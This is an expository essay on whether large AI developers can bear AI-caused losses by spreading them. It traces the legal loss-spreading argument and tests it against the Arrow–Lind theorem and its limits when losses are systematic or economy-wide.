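# Systematic risk and the limits of diversification for economy-wide AI losses

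## Why large AI developers are said to be the best bearers of AI losses

Tort law determines when courts make one party pay for harm it has caused another. It is unclear how well it fits general-purpose AI. A single injury can involve the company that trained a model, another that built a product on it, a business that deployed the product and the person who used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it can also be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

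Some legal scholars argue that developers should pay for AI losses. One reason is deterrence, since a company that pays for accidents has a motive to prevent them. They also argue that when accidents happen anyway, a large company can bear the loss at less cost than the people harmed, so the law should make the company pay. This second argument, which lawyers call the loss-spreading argument, long predates AI.

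### The argument

Suppose a medical chatbot with a million subscribers gives one of them advice that costs $500,000 in treatment and lost earnings, while the others lose nothing. If that subscriber bears the loss, it ruins one household. If the developer has to pay, it can spread the loss by charging each subscriber fifty cents more, by buying liability insurance so that the insurer's other customers help to pay, or by accepting a lower profit, so that each shareholder loses a little. The total is still $500,000, but each person bears an amount they will hardly notice.

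Spreading losses through prices works best when a company can forecast them. *Corporate Behavior and the Social Efficiency of Tort Law* (Siliciano, 1987) set out the standard model, in which a manufacturer that must pay for accidents treats them like any other operating expense and builds them into its prices. A manufacturer with unusually high accident costs therefore charges more than its rivals. A company that has suffered a huge, unexpected loss cannot easily recover it afterwards by raising prices, because its rivals have had no such loss and need not raise theirs. Spreading large, unexpected losses therefore depends mostly on insurers and shareholders. The formal support for relying on shareholders is a theorem that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published in 1970, under which the cost of bearing a shared risk can shrink towards nothing as more people share it.

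The loss-spreading argument also favours strict liability over negligence, because a company's carelessness does not affect how well it can bear a loss. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes that American law already applies strict liability to injuries from defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual activities that stay highly risky even when people take reasonable care.

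### From exploding bottles to driverless cars

The best-known early statement comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. The majority upheld her award on grounds of negligence. The bottler controlled the charging and inspection of its bottles, and sound bottles do not usually explode when people handle them with care, so the jury could infer negligence from the explosion.

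Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the pretence of fault and make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not anyone had been negligent. His first reason was prevention. His second was that an injury may be "an overwhelming misfortune to the person injured, and a needless one", because the manufacturer can insure the risk and see it "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". He wrote that such injuries may strike haphazardly, but that the risk of them is "a constant risk and a general one". That is close to an insurer's description of a good risk, because a bottler with some years of records can estimate fairly well how many waitresses will pick up a bad bottle, even though nobody can predict which ones.

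Traynor combined prevention and spreading, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi separated them in a 1961 article, complaining that "to say 'risk distribution' is really to say very little". Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, recounts the three meanings Calabresi found in the phrase: how liability allocates scarce resources, the spreading of losses across society, and a distribution of wealth that is desirable for some reason. The economic analysis of tort that grew out of the article uses the first two in a fixed order. Liability rules should first induce injurers to take whatever care is worth its cost, and then spread the remaining risk to keep insurance costs low. Spreading has limits even for this remaining risk. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi*, which credits Calabresi with making insurance one of the aims of tort law, lists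 correlated risks and catastrophic losses among the factors that affect how well liability serves that aim.

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, applied the argument to accidents that autonomous machines cause and nobody can explain. In his example, a driverless car is programmed to put avoiding people above everything else, but when a pedestrian darts into the road, it brakes gently and hits her. Its mechanical parts worked perfectly, so she cannot show a manufacturing defect, and proving that a better design was available would take expensive experts and might fail anyway. Vladeck proposed strict liability for this narrow class of cases. He argued that blameless victims deserve redress, the car's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices, everyone saves on litigation, and a predictable rule is better for innovation than a search for fault.

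Vladeck called the result court-compelled insurance, with an "insurance premium" included in the price of the car. He expected driverless cars to be much safer than the cars they replace, so he did not base his argument on danger. He wanted manufacturers to pay for rare, scattered accidents, much like the bottle accidents Traynor wrote about. He was also unsure that the manufacturer should pay alone when another firm's sensors or code might have caused the accident, and suggested holding all the companies behind the car jointly liable. The same doubt applies to an AI developer whose model is part of someone else's product.

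*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) reports that mainstream tort theory recommends strict liability for commercial AI distributors because negligence inside an opaque system is hard to prove. Geistfeld disagrees with the recommendation. Many victims already have health insurance, so a developer's liability policy would often duplicate their coverage, and consumers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave consumers worse off unless the gain in safety exceeds the extra cost of insurance. Traynor had compared the manufacturer with an injured person who was unprepared for the expense. The manufacturer's advantage as a bearer of ordinary losses looks much smaller when compared with that person's health insurer.

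### Preventing a loss and bearing it

The best risk bearer is easily confused with the cheapest cost avoider, which is the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* associates the latter term with Calabresi's 1970 book. The best risk bearer is the party that can carry an uncertain loss at the lowest cost, whether or not it could have helped prevent it.

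A two-person workshop that makes ladders is the cheapest cost avoider if it can test every rung for a dollar and nobody else can find a hidden crack so cheaply. But a single award of $500,000 would put it out of business. The national chain that sells the ladders cannot see inside a rung, but it is the best risk bearer because it could pay the same award out of a morning's revenue.

The usual case for "enterprise liability", the doctrine that a business should pay for the accidents it produces, assumes that the business is well placed both to bear losses and to prevent them. Rabin, in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, takes from the legal scholar George Priest a definition in which the enterprise spreads risk better than victims can and is generally in a better position to respond to safety incentives. A large AI developer may well fit both descriptions, but each needs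 its own evidence. For example, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic risks, largely because they are the least-cost avoiders, but this does not establish whether they can bear the losses well.

### What it costs to bear a risk

Most people would rather lose $500 for certain than face a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000, although the average loss is the same. Economists call this risk aversion and explain it by the fact that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. The risk premium is the amount beyond the expected loss that someone would pay to avoid the uncertainty.

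Suppose a person has $100,000, faces a 1 in 100 risk of losing $50,000, and values an extra dollar twice as much whenever their wealth halves. Economists would give this person a relative risk aversion, written γ, of 1; a higher γ means that the value of a dollar rises faster as wealth falls. In the standard model (logarithmic utility), the person values this position the same as a certain $100,000 × 0.5^0.01, or $99,309, so they would pay up to $691 for full cover. Of this, $500 is the expected loss and $191 is the risk premium. The expected loss is the same whoever bears the risk, but the premium varies, so the best risk bearer is whoever can hold the risk for the smallest premium.

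There are two ways to lower the premium. One is risk pooling, which combines many separate risks so that their average becomes predictable. An insurer that covers 10,000 such people, with independent losses, expects 100 claims a year, give or take about ten. Its cost per customer will be between $400 and $600 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats pooling as the main business of insurance, which uses the law of large numbers to turn large, uncertain costs into small and very certain ones.

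Risk spreading divides one risk among many people. Suppose that 1,000 people with $100,000 each agree to share a single 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000. The group will still lose either $50,000 or nothing, so its loss is no more predictable than before. But each member can lose at most $50, which barely changes what a dollar is worth to them. Their risk premiums total about 12 cents, compared with $191 for one person bearing the whole risk.

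How well either method works depends on whether the risk is idiosyncratic or systematic. Idiosyncratic risk is unrelated to how the rest of the economy is doing. For example, a fire in one company's warehouse barely affects an investor who owns shares in five hundred companies. Systematic risk moves with total wealth or consumption. A deep recession lowers the value of most of those shares at the same time, and the investor can't remove that risk by rearranging the portfolio.

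Some recent work on AI liability already relies on the distinction between idiosyncratic and systematic risk. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), supports no-fault liability for physical injuries from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots, partly because the risk that remains after reasonable precautions is idiosyncratic and insurable. He rejects it for AI that gives financial advice. The developer may still be the cheapest cost avoider for negligent advice, but the remaining risk is market risk, and a company that had to cover every client's losses in a crash would be insuring against something it cannot control. Logue sorts cases by type of harm, but physical harm could also be systematic if it were large enough.

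Company law sets another limit, because under limited liability shareholders can lose only what they put into their shares. Siliciano listed limited liability and bankruptcy among the lawful ways companies escape liability. Without insurance, a developer with $50 billion in assets that causes $200 billion of harm can pay for at most a quarter of it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because the award exceeds the assets within reach. The victims bear the other $150 billion, and those losses remain unevenly spread among them.

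### Four sizes of loss

The strength of the loss-spreading argument depends on the size of the loss, so it helps to distinguish four sizes. The argument is strongest for the smallest, and the question is which of the larger sizes it also covers.

The smallest kind of loss is harm to one customer, such as bad medical advice or an unexplained car accident. These harms are mostly unrelated to one another and to the state of the economy, so a large developer can pool or spread the losses. The main dispute is whether the victim's own insurer could do so more cheaply.

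A larger loss arises when the same fault harms many customers at once but the total remains small beside national wealth. Software is prone to such losses because every copy of a model has the same flaws. In a precedent from the car industry that Vladeck recounts, Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration and settled the owners' claims for economic loss for $1.3 billion, although engineers could not identify a specific defect. Pooling claims inside the company helps little when they share a cause and arrive together, but spreading the loss across many people still helps. Divided among ten million people, $1.3 billion comes to $130 each.

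An economy-wide AI loss is one large enough to noticeably lower total consumption or wealth, such as an AI-driven failure that stopped payments or electricity across several countries for months. The developer's customers, its shareholders and its insurers' other policyholders would all become poorer at the same time, so the developer could pass its loss on only to people who had just suffered losses themselves.

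Human extinction would be the largest AI loss, and it would leave no court to award damages and nobody to collect them. Trout describes governments as judgment-proof against existential risks, just as companies are.

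## How the Arrow–Lind theorem makes the cost of a shared risk vanish

Arrow and Lind developed the theorem in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* to answer whether a government should discount investments such as dams and roads in the same way as a private investor. Discounting a future payment means working out what it is worth today. At 3% a year, $100 million due in twenty years is worth about $55 million now, while at 7% it is worth about $26 million. Private investors want a higher return from uncertain projects, so they discount them at a higher rate. A dam that looks worth building at 3% may well not look worth building at 7%.

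Randall recalls that most economists in 1970 saw discounting as a matter of efficient capital markets, so they thought public investments had to earn the market rate of return, suitably adjusted. If public projects did not face the same charge for risk as private ones, the government would draw money away from private projects with better returns. Paul Samuelson and William Vickrey disagreed. They argued that a government holds so many different projects that good and bad luck cancel out, which leaves public investment as a whole practically free of risk.

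Samuelson and Vickrey's argument relies on risk pooling, while Arrow and Lind reached the same conclusion through risk spreading. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes Arrow and Lind as saying that their result holds "not because the government is able to pool investments" but because it distributes the risk of any one investment among a large number of people. Even a government that had only ever built one dam could therefore rely on the result. People still confuse the two arguments. For example, *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier, 2025) describes the theorem as a claim about the government's ability to pool many diverse projects. The difference matters for AI liability because a developer may face a single very large loss.

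### Why the total cost shrinks

*The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, a chapter of the textbook *Public Finance*, gives two conditions under which a government can judge a project by its expected net benefit alone. The project's net benefits must be independent of national income, and the government must spread them over a sufficiently large population. The risk premium, summed over everyone, then tends to zero as the population grows. A liability is in effect an investment with a negative return, so the same reasoning applies to losses.

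As expected, each person's premium gets smaller as more people share the risk. The total of all the premiums also shrinks, though it could have stayed the same because more people bear one. Gallagher and Snow describe this second result as the more decisive part of the argument.

The total risk premium shrinks because each person's premium depends on both how much they stand to lose and how much more a dollar would matter to them after the loss. When twice as many people share a risk, each stands to lose half as much, and this smaller loss would raise the value of a dollar to them by only about half as much. Each premium therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous size. There are twice as many premiums, so the total falls by about half.

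The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a farmer who can build a flood defence that brings in £350 if there is a flood and costs £100 if there is not. The variance of this payoff, meaning its average squared distance from the expected value, is 32,400. If two people share the project equally, the variance for each is 8,100, a quarter as much. With an income of about £4,800 and a relative risk aversion of 1, the farmer's premium for the project's own variability is about £3.40. If two such people share the project, the premium is about 84 pence each, or £1.69 in total.

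For small risks the general formula is short. Suppose n people, each with wealth W, take equal shares of a risk with variance V. Each person's share has a variance of V/n², so

premium per person ≈ ½ × (γ/W) × V/n²

and, adding up over n people,

total premium ≈ ½ × (γ/W) × V/n.

The formula for each person's premium has no term that falls only as fast as 1/n. If it did, the total across n people would never shrink. The textbook's proof explains why there is no such term by treating a person's expected utility as a function of their share in the project and finding how utility changes as the share rises from zero. That change equals the expected return times the average value of an extra dollar, plus the average of the project's random ups and downs, each weighted by what an extra dollar is worth when it occurs. If the ups and downs are unrelated to the person's income, the weights favour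 neither good outcomes nor bad ones, and the second part is zero. A very small share of an independent risk therefore costs only its expected loss, and the premium appears only as the share grows.

### A $10 billion loss

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI failure causes a loss of $10 billion, unrelated to anything else in the economy. The expected loss is $100 million. Each person who shares the loss has $100,000 and γ = 4, so a 1% fall in wealth makes an extra dollar worth about 4% more to them. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($10 billion)², and the formula gives the following results.

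| People sharing | Loss for each, if it happens | Risk premium for each | Total risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $19.80 | $19.8 million |
| 10 million | $1,000 | 20 cents | $1.98 million |
| 100 million | $100 | 0.2 cents | $0.2 million |

The expected loss is $100 million in every row. Uncertainty adds about 20% to that cost with 1 million sharers, but only about 0.2% with 100 million. That is too little to worry about, so a rule that assigns the loss to whoever can spread it this widely removes nearly all of the risk premium.

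The formula is an approximation that gets worse as each person's share of the loss grows. If γ stays at 4 at every level of wealth, the exact premium for 10 million people is $2.01 million, very close to the formula's result. For 1 million people, who would each lose a tenth of their wealth, it is about $23.6 million. For 200,000 people, who would each lose half their wealth, it is about $346 million, more than three times the expected loss.

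The number of people is also partly a proxy for their combined wealth. In the formula, n appears only in the product nW, the combined wealth of everyone sharing the loss, which is $100 billion for the first group, $1 trillion for the second and $10 trillion for the third. The total premium is small when the loss is small relative to that wealth. Adding people lowers the premium because each brings another $100,000, but adding people who own almost nothing would raise it.

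### A shorter proof

*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) gives a short proof that drops the assumption in Arrow and Lind's formal proof that people are identical. Let x be a person's income without the project and r the change the project makes to it, both uncertain. Let u(x) be the value the person places on income x, and u′(x) the value of one more dollar. The person gains from the project if u(x + r) − u(x) is positive on average.

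1. In any given outcome, the mean value theorem of calculus allows this difference to be written as r × u′(x + θr), where θ is some number between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply by n, which does not affect whether the average is positive. As the population grows, assume that nr approaches some random amount R. With equal shares, R is just the return on the whole project. The individual change r must then shrink to zero, so u′(x + θr) approaches u′(x).
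3. What remains is the average of R × u′(x). If R and x are independent, this equals the average of R times the average of u′(x).
4. An extra dollar always has some value, so u′(x) is positive, and the person gains exactly when the average of R is positive.

The last step doesn't depend on how much the person dislikes risk, so a timid person and a bold one would judge the project the same way, as long as their shares are small enough. The proof also needs some technical conditions, such as marginal utility that changes smoothly, but the substantive assumptions enter in steps 2 and 3.

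### What has to be true

Step 3 assumes independence. Gollier points out that Arrow and Lind themselves said their results depend on returns being "independent of other components of national income". Foldes and Rees thought this assumption unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns rise and fall with the economy. The assumption fails badly for a loss that makes everyone poorer at once.

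Step 2 requires each person's share to shrink towards nothing relative to the rest of that person's income. Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, gives an example where this condition fails. A project with a lognormally distributed return is everybody's only source of income, and people have logarithmic utility (γ = 1). The project is worth less than its expected return by the same proportion no matter how many people share it, because even a tiny share is still that person's whole income. If the logarithm of the return has a standard deviation of 0.5, for instance, the discount is about 12%, whether there are ten sharers or ten million.

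Foldes and Rees list three cases in which the shares do not shrink. The first is a pure public good, such as clean air, where each person gets the whole benefit however many others there are. The second is a project whose scale has to grow with the population, such as a national electricity grid. The third is a project whose effects, including uncompensated side effects, fall on a small group.

All three have counterparts among AI losses. The second is probably the most awkward for a company that hopes to spread losses through its prices, because harm from a faulty model can grow with the number of people who use it. Suppose a flaw does an average of $100 of damage per customer. With 1 million customers the loss is $100 million, and with 100 million customers it is $10 billion, but the cost per customer is $100 either way. That cost falls only if people outside the customer base, such as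 shareholders or an insurer's other policyholders, bear part of the loss.

The theorem also assumes that the government collects every benefit, pays every cost, and passes the full net result on to the public by changing taxes. Arrow and Lind acknowledged that this was unrealistic. The equivalent in a liability case would be a developer that fully compensates every victim. If a court awards a victim $200,000 for a loss of $500,000, the other $300,000 stays with one household, however widely the cost of the award is spread. Victims also bear whatever a judgment-proof company cannot pay.

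Foldes and Rees's main objection is that citizens in Arrow and Lind's model effectively receive a fixed fraction of the project's return, whereas real governments mostly raise or lower tax rates. Suppose a project's profits allow a cut in a proportional income tax, and the cut is worth $100 a year on average to someone who earns $40,000 in bad years and $80,000 in good ones. That person gets about $67 in a bad year and $133 in a good year. Even if the project has nothing to do with the person's earnings, the tax system makes the benefit larger when those earnings are higher, which is when the person needs it least.

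Because taxes depend on incomes, the theorem needs more than independence between a project's returns and people's earnings. Foldes and Rees show that, apart from some unappealing special cases, the independence condition requires project income to be free of tax and the government to keep none of it to finance its spending. An irrigation scheme would fail this test because it raises farmers' incomes, which are taxed. They conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances, which seems right for the exact result. The link between taxes and incomes can also reduce risk. If a project makes a loss, the link helps a little, since a tax rise would take more in good years. Foldes and Rees also note that taxes may make the public's gains from a project move against people's incomes, in which case ignoring the tax system understates the project's worth. In practice, a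 weak link leaves a risk premium that does not vanish but may still be small, and their note does not estimate its size.

### From taxpayers to shareholders

The proof does not require a government. Sharpe and Tani's *Size matters* describes the theorem as the public-sector version of a familiar result about insurance syndicates. When the members' incomes are unrelated to the syndicate's payoffs, the syndicate acts closer to risk-neutral as its membership grows. A company with many owners can divide a loss similarly. If 10 million people with $100,000 each hold equal stakes in an AI developer, and it pays out $10 billion, each loses $1,000 in share value and the total risk premium is again $1.98 million.

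In one respect the theorem fits shareholders better than taxpayers. Foldes and Rees called Arrow and Lind's way of distributing returns a "100 percent dividend", meaning that each person gets a fixed proportion of the whole return. Shares work this way. A person who owns a ten-millionth of a company bears a ten-millionth of its losses regardless of their income that year, so most of the objection about tax rates does not apply to shareholders.

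Arrow and Lind mentioned corporations in a passage that Bednarek and Moszoro (2014) quote in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem Revisited* and call incidental to an article about public investment. Arrow and Lind wrote that the cost of bearing a company's risk will be very small for a stockholder whose stake is a small part of their income, and that managers acting for such stockholders would "essentially ignore risks and choose investments with the highest expected returns". Finance theorists and practitioners also typically want firms to be risk neutral, according to *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022), but only towards "unsystematic", or idiosyncratic, risks.

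Arrow and Lind's remark holds only if each stake is small, which a large number of shareholders does not guarantee. Suppose a founder worth $50 billion owns a fifth of the developer, and 10 million investors with $100,000 each own the rest equally. The founder's share of the $10 billion loss would be $2 billion. By the same formula, the founder's risk premium is about $1.6 million and the other investors' premiums total about $1.3 million, so the founder has a fifth of the loss but more than half of the cost of bearing it. The combined premium of about $2.9 million is still small beside the expected loss of $100 million. Concentrated ownership therefore weakens the argument for shareholders as risk bearers, but does not come close to overturning it for a loss of this size. Employees may be a more serious exception, because someone who has most of their savings in company stock, and could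 lose their job the same week the stock falls, does not hold a small share in the sense the theorem requires.

The theorem requires only that a risk be spread across many people, but ordinary investors can usually pool many risks as well. Magill compares his version of the theorem, in which idiosyncratic risk disappears as more people share one project, with Stephen Ross's theory of asset prices, in which it disappears as more assets are added to a portfolio. A saver who owns a small slice of each of five hundred companies benefits from both effects.

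Bednarek and Moszoro tested whether ownership matters in this way in markets, using data on more than 5,000 non-financial companies listed on American exchanges between 1980 and 2012. They measured how concentrated each company's shares were among institutions such as pension and mutual funds. Companies with more dispersed owners had higher share prices relative to their earnings. They also held less cash and put more into fixed assets, as one would expect if their managers worried less about risk. The pattern persisted after controlling for how easily the shares traded and how the companies were governed.

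This is in the direction Arrow and Lind would predict, but it is weak evidence that risk spreading is the cause. Bednarek and Moszoro report that a 1% rise in concentration lowers the price–earnings ratio by between 2% and 7%. If that held for larger changes, halving the concentration would at least double the ratio, which seems far too much for risk sharing to explain. The measure also counts institutions rather than the savers who finally bear a loss. A pension fund with a tenth of a company's shares appears in the data as one concentrated owner, although it may pass the risk on to several million members.

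## What changes when the loss arrives with a fall in everyone's wealth

Sharing a $10 billion loss among 100 million people cost almost nothing beyond the expected loss, because the loss was no more likely to come in bad times than in good ones. If the loss instead comes during a collapse that has already cut everyone's income by 30%, a $100 share is still a small part of what each person has. But they would miss each of those dollars much more, and splitting the loss into smaller shares would not change that.

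An economy-wide AI loss can also be so large that people's shares stay large however it is divided. This problem is separate from dependence, and it weakens the loss-spreading argument more.

### A charge that sharing cannot shrink

Magill extended the Arrow–Lind theorem to projects whose returns are related to people's incomes. Suppose a project pays an uncertain total z, which is negative if the project is a liability. Each of n people takes an equal share. A person's other income is y, and u′(y) is the value to them of one more dollar at that income. E[ ] is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

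1. One person's share is z/n. If n is large, the share is too small to change what a dollar is worth to them, so on average it adds E[u′(y) × z]/n to their well-being.
2. Dividing by E[u′(y)], the average value of a dollar they are certain to receive, turns this into money. Adding up over n people with the same preferences and prospects cancels the n, so the whole project is worth E[u′(y) × z] / E[u′(y)].
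3. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, written cov. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. As n grows, therefore,

total value → E[z] − δ, where δ = −cov(u′(y), z) / E[u′(y)].

E[z] is the project's expected return, and δ is a deduction for how the return varies with people's incomes. An extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. If the project does well when they do, the covariance between its return and the value of an extra dollar is negative and δ is positive, so the project is worth less than its expected return. If the return z is independent of income y, δ is zero and Arrow and Lind's result holds. When people differ, each has their own δ, and Magill subtracts the average.

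The number of people sharing the loss does not appear in δ. When that number doubles, each person's charge for dependence only halves, while the premium for a project's own variability falls by more than half, so the total charge for dependence does not change.

When few people share a loss, its cost can also be ambiguous, because the most they would pay to get rid of it may differ from the least they would accept to take it on. Magill shows that the two amounts converge as the shares shrink, so a widely shared loss has a single cost.

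### The $10 billion loss in a slump

In this example, the chance of a $10 billion loss is still 1%, but whenever the loss happens, each sharer has $70,000 to spend instead of $100,000, before paying their share of it. As before, γ = 4.

- In the slump, a dollar is worth 0.7^−4 = 4.16 times as much as in normal times. This is its marginal-utility weight.
- The average weight is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4.16 = 1.03.
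- The cost of the loss is 0.01 × $10 billion × 4.16 / 1.03, or about $404 million.

The expected loss is still $100 million, so the charge for dependence, δ, is about $304 million. In finance theory, a stochastic discount factor is a full set of such weights, one for each future state and adjusted for delay.

The $404 million is the limit as shares become very small. The next table shows the total that different numbers of sharers would pay to be rid of the risk, including the premium for the loss's own variability.

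| People sharing | Loss for each, if it happens | Total cost if the loss is unrelated to incomes | Total cost if it comes in the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $50,000 | $446 million | $4.5 billion |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $124 million | $548 million |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $102 million | $415 million |
| 100 million | $100 | $100 million | $405 million |

Spreading the loss beyond 10 million people barely reduces the cost of bearing it in either case, but in the slump that cost levels off at four times the expected loss. A developer with 100 million shareholders, or even a billion, could not make that cost negligible.

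Spreading the loss is still far better than leaving it with a few victims. If 200,000 people bear it during the slump, each has only $20,000 left, and the total cost is more than ten times what it would be with 100 million sharers. The link between the loss and the slump therefore refutes the claim that a widely held company can bear a loss for little more than its average, but not the weaker claim that the company can bear it more cheaply than the people harmed, as long as the bill is small beside the sharers' remaining wealth.

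The fourfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If γ is 2, the cost in the slump is about $202 million, and if γ is 1, it is about $142 million. With γ at 4, a 10% fall in consumption gives $152 million and a 50% fall gives about $1.4 billion. The cost also falls to about $254 million if the slump accompanies the loss only half the time and never happens without it.

### Losses that follow the business cycle

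In a second version of his result, Magill assumes that people's incomes and the project's return both depend on a common factor, such as the state of the business cycle. The return is β times this factor, plus a part unrelated to anyone's income. The charge is then β times a fixed amount, so a project whose return moves twice as much with the cycle has twice the charge.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, with consumption 5% above or below its average, and γ = 4. A project pays $110 million in good years and $90 million in bad ones. Its average payment is $100 million, but it is worth about $98 million when widely shared. If it paid $120 million in good years and $80 million in bad ones, it would be worth about $96 million. Adding a coin toss for $50 million that is unrelated to the economy would change neither value if enough people shared the result.

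The charge can also be negative. A project that pays $90 million in good years and $110 million in bad ones is worth about $102 million, more than its average payment, because it partly offsets falls in people's other income. Making such a project more volatile raises its value, since it then pays more in the years when people need the money.

A loss that comes in good times costs less than its expected value. If the 1% chance of losing $10 billion came with consumption 30% above normal, it would cost about $35 million, compared with an expected value of $100 million. A link to the economy therefore makes an AI loss more costly only if the loss comes when people are poorer. Whether particular AI harms would do so is an empirical question.

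### When the victims and the sharers are the same people

If 100 million people each lose $30,000 in the slump, their losses total $3 trillion, which is 300 times the $10 billion bill.

Suppose a court orders the developer responsible to pay for the whole loss, and the developer somehow can. If the money ultimately comes from the same 100 million people, each receives $30,000 in compensation and pays an average of $30,000 to fund it. Apart from legal fees, the country's total wealth is unchanged.

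An economy-wide loss breaks the condition that each person's share must shrink towards nothing as the population grows. Foldes and Rees had noted that this condition fails for a project whose scale grows with the population, as an economy-wide loss does. Adding another 100 million people does not reduce each person's share if each of them has also lost $30,000.

With γ = 4 and $100,000 to begin with, a person would pay about $630 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $30,000. The expected loss is $300, so the other $330 is a risk premium, which adds up to about $33 billion over 100 million people. The $630 is about twice the expected loss, while the extra bill in the slump cost four times its expected value. The ratio is lower here because the first dollars of the $30,000 come out of a normal income and have a weight close to 1, which rises to about 4.16 only for the last dollars. A further bill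 comes after the whole $30,000 is gone, so its weight starts at about 4.16.

If another 900 million people had $100,000 each and were untouched by the disaster, sharing the $3 trillion loss with them would bring each person's loss down to $3,000. The risk premiums would then total about $1.9 billion instead of $33 billion. The amount of wealth outside the disaster therefore limits how far the loss can be spread. A loss confined to one country can in principle be shared with people abroad, but a global loss leaves nobody outside it to share with.

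Compensation can still help a great deal when the losses are unequal. If half of the 100 million people lose $60,000 each and the other half lose nothing, the total is again $3 trillion. Someone who did not know which half they would be in would find this about as bad as having $49,400 for certain. Dividing the loss equally would leave everyone with $70,000. Liability could in principle achieve this, an improvement worth more than $20,000 a person, but it could not bring everyone back to $100,000.

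### What the best possible sharing achieves

The examples so far divide losses equally, but an unequal division might cost less. Suppose that 40% of the people sharing the $10 billion bill kept their full incomes during the slump. With equal shares, the cost would be the average for the two groups, about $282 million. If only the people with full incomes paid, each would lose $250, and the total cost would be just over $100 million.

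But these people could also take on some of the others' lost income. If everyone had agreed beforehand to share all such losses, the lucky group would already be paying for part of them when the developer's bill arrived, so a dollar would be worth more to that group too.

Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, and Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, are the usual sources for the general principle. Borch wrote about insurance companies that exchange parts of their portfolios, but his reasoning applies to any group. An arrangement is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change could make one member better off without making another worse off.

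Suppose two towns each earn $100 million a year, and a storm that hits only one of them destroys $40 million of its income. If the towns are equally averse to risk and equally likely to be hit, they should agree to split the loss, so that each has $80 million whichever one is hit. A storm that hits both destroys $40 million in each, leaving $120 million between them. They can take $60 million each or divide it unevenly, but no contract can give them both $80 million.

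Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, gives the condition that an efficient arrangement has to meet. For any two members r and s, and in every outcome,

k_r × u_r′(y_r) = k_s × u_s′(y_s),

where y_r is what member r ends up with and k_r is a constant that reflects how good a deal r has in the arrangement as a whole. If the condition failed, one member would value money in a storm year, compared with money in a calm year, more highly than another did. They could then trade one for the other and both gain.

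It follows that each member's final income depends only on the group's total. If the total falls, at least one person must have less, which raises the value of a dollar to them. To keep the two sides equal, the value of a dollar must rise for everyone else too, so they must also have less. Hara and Kuzmics (2004), in *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, trace this result to Borch and Wilson and use the term "comonotonicity" for the property that all incomes rise and fall together. Efficient sharing removes idiosyncratic risk, because a loss to one person that leaves the total unchanged doesn't affect anyone's final income, but everyone still bears part of any change in the total.

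Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, calls this the mutuality principle and relates it to the economic effects of pandemics. COVID-19 also prompted Assa and Boonen (2022), in *Risk-Sharing and Contingent Premia in the Presence of Systematic Risk*, to model people who start with the same wealth and face a rare shock that hits all of them. In their model, the best arrangement gives everyone the average of society's wealth after the shock. A premium collected in advance cannot achieve this because the average loss is uncertain, so they propose a "contingent premium" that members pay once the losses are known. The pool then works more like a tax than an ordinary insurance policy, spreading the losses evenly without reducing the average loss.

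Members can take different slices of the loss. Borch measures each member's willingness to bear risk by their risk tolerance, which in the standard model is consumption divided by γ. For small changes, each member's slice is proportional to their risk tolerance. Suppose half the population has γ = 2, the other half has γ = 6, and both normally consume the same amount. If total consumption falls slightly, the more tolerant half should bear three quarters of the fall. If it falls by 30%, efficient sharing cuts their consumption by about 43% and that of the more cautious half by about 17%. A dollar is then worth about three times its normal value to both groups. The tolerant half would want payment in normal times for agreeing to bear the larger share, as an insurer does.

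There could therefore still be a case for placing systematic losses on shareholders if they are more tolerant of risk than other people, but they would have to be paid for bearing a real burden. Borch also points out that if one member of the group were risk neutral, meaning that they cared only about the average outcome, that member should carry all the risk. The loss-spreading argument in effect treats a large developer as that member. Its shareholders can collectively come close to risk neutrality for a small, independent loss, but in an economy-wide loss they are poorer along with everyone else and are no longer close to risk neutral.

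Markets may not achieve even this sharing. In his 1962 article, Borch found that when each participant takes the price of risk as given, the market will not in general reach an efficient arrangement, so the participants have to negotiate. In his 1985 model, competition does lead to an efficient arrangement, but the model assumes a complete market, one that can price any portfolio of risks.

### What is left of the theorem

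Baumstark and Gollier (2014), in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, accept that where the theorem's conditions hold, governments should discount a project's benefits at the risk-free rate, the rate for payments that are certain. In their view, a "fallacious interpretation" extended this treatment to risky public projects in general and contributed to four decades of public-sector growth in several Western countries. That seems like a lot of influence to attribute to one theorem, but the mistake they describe is real, because it applies a result about independent risks to any risk that a large enough body holds.

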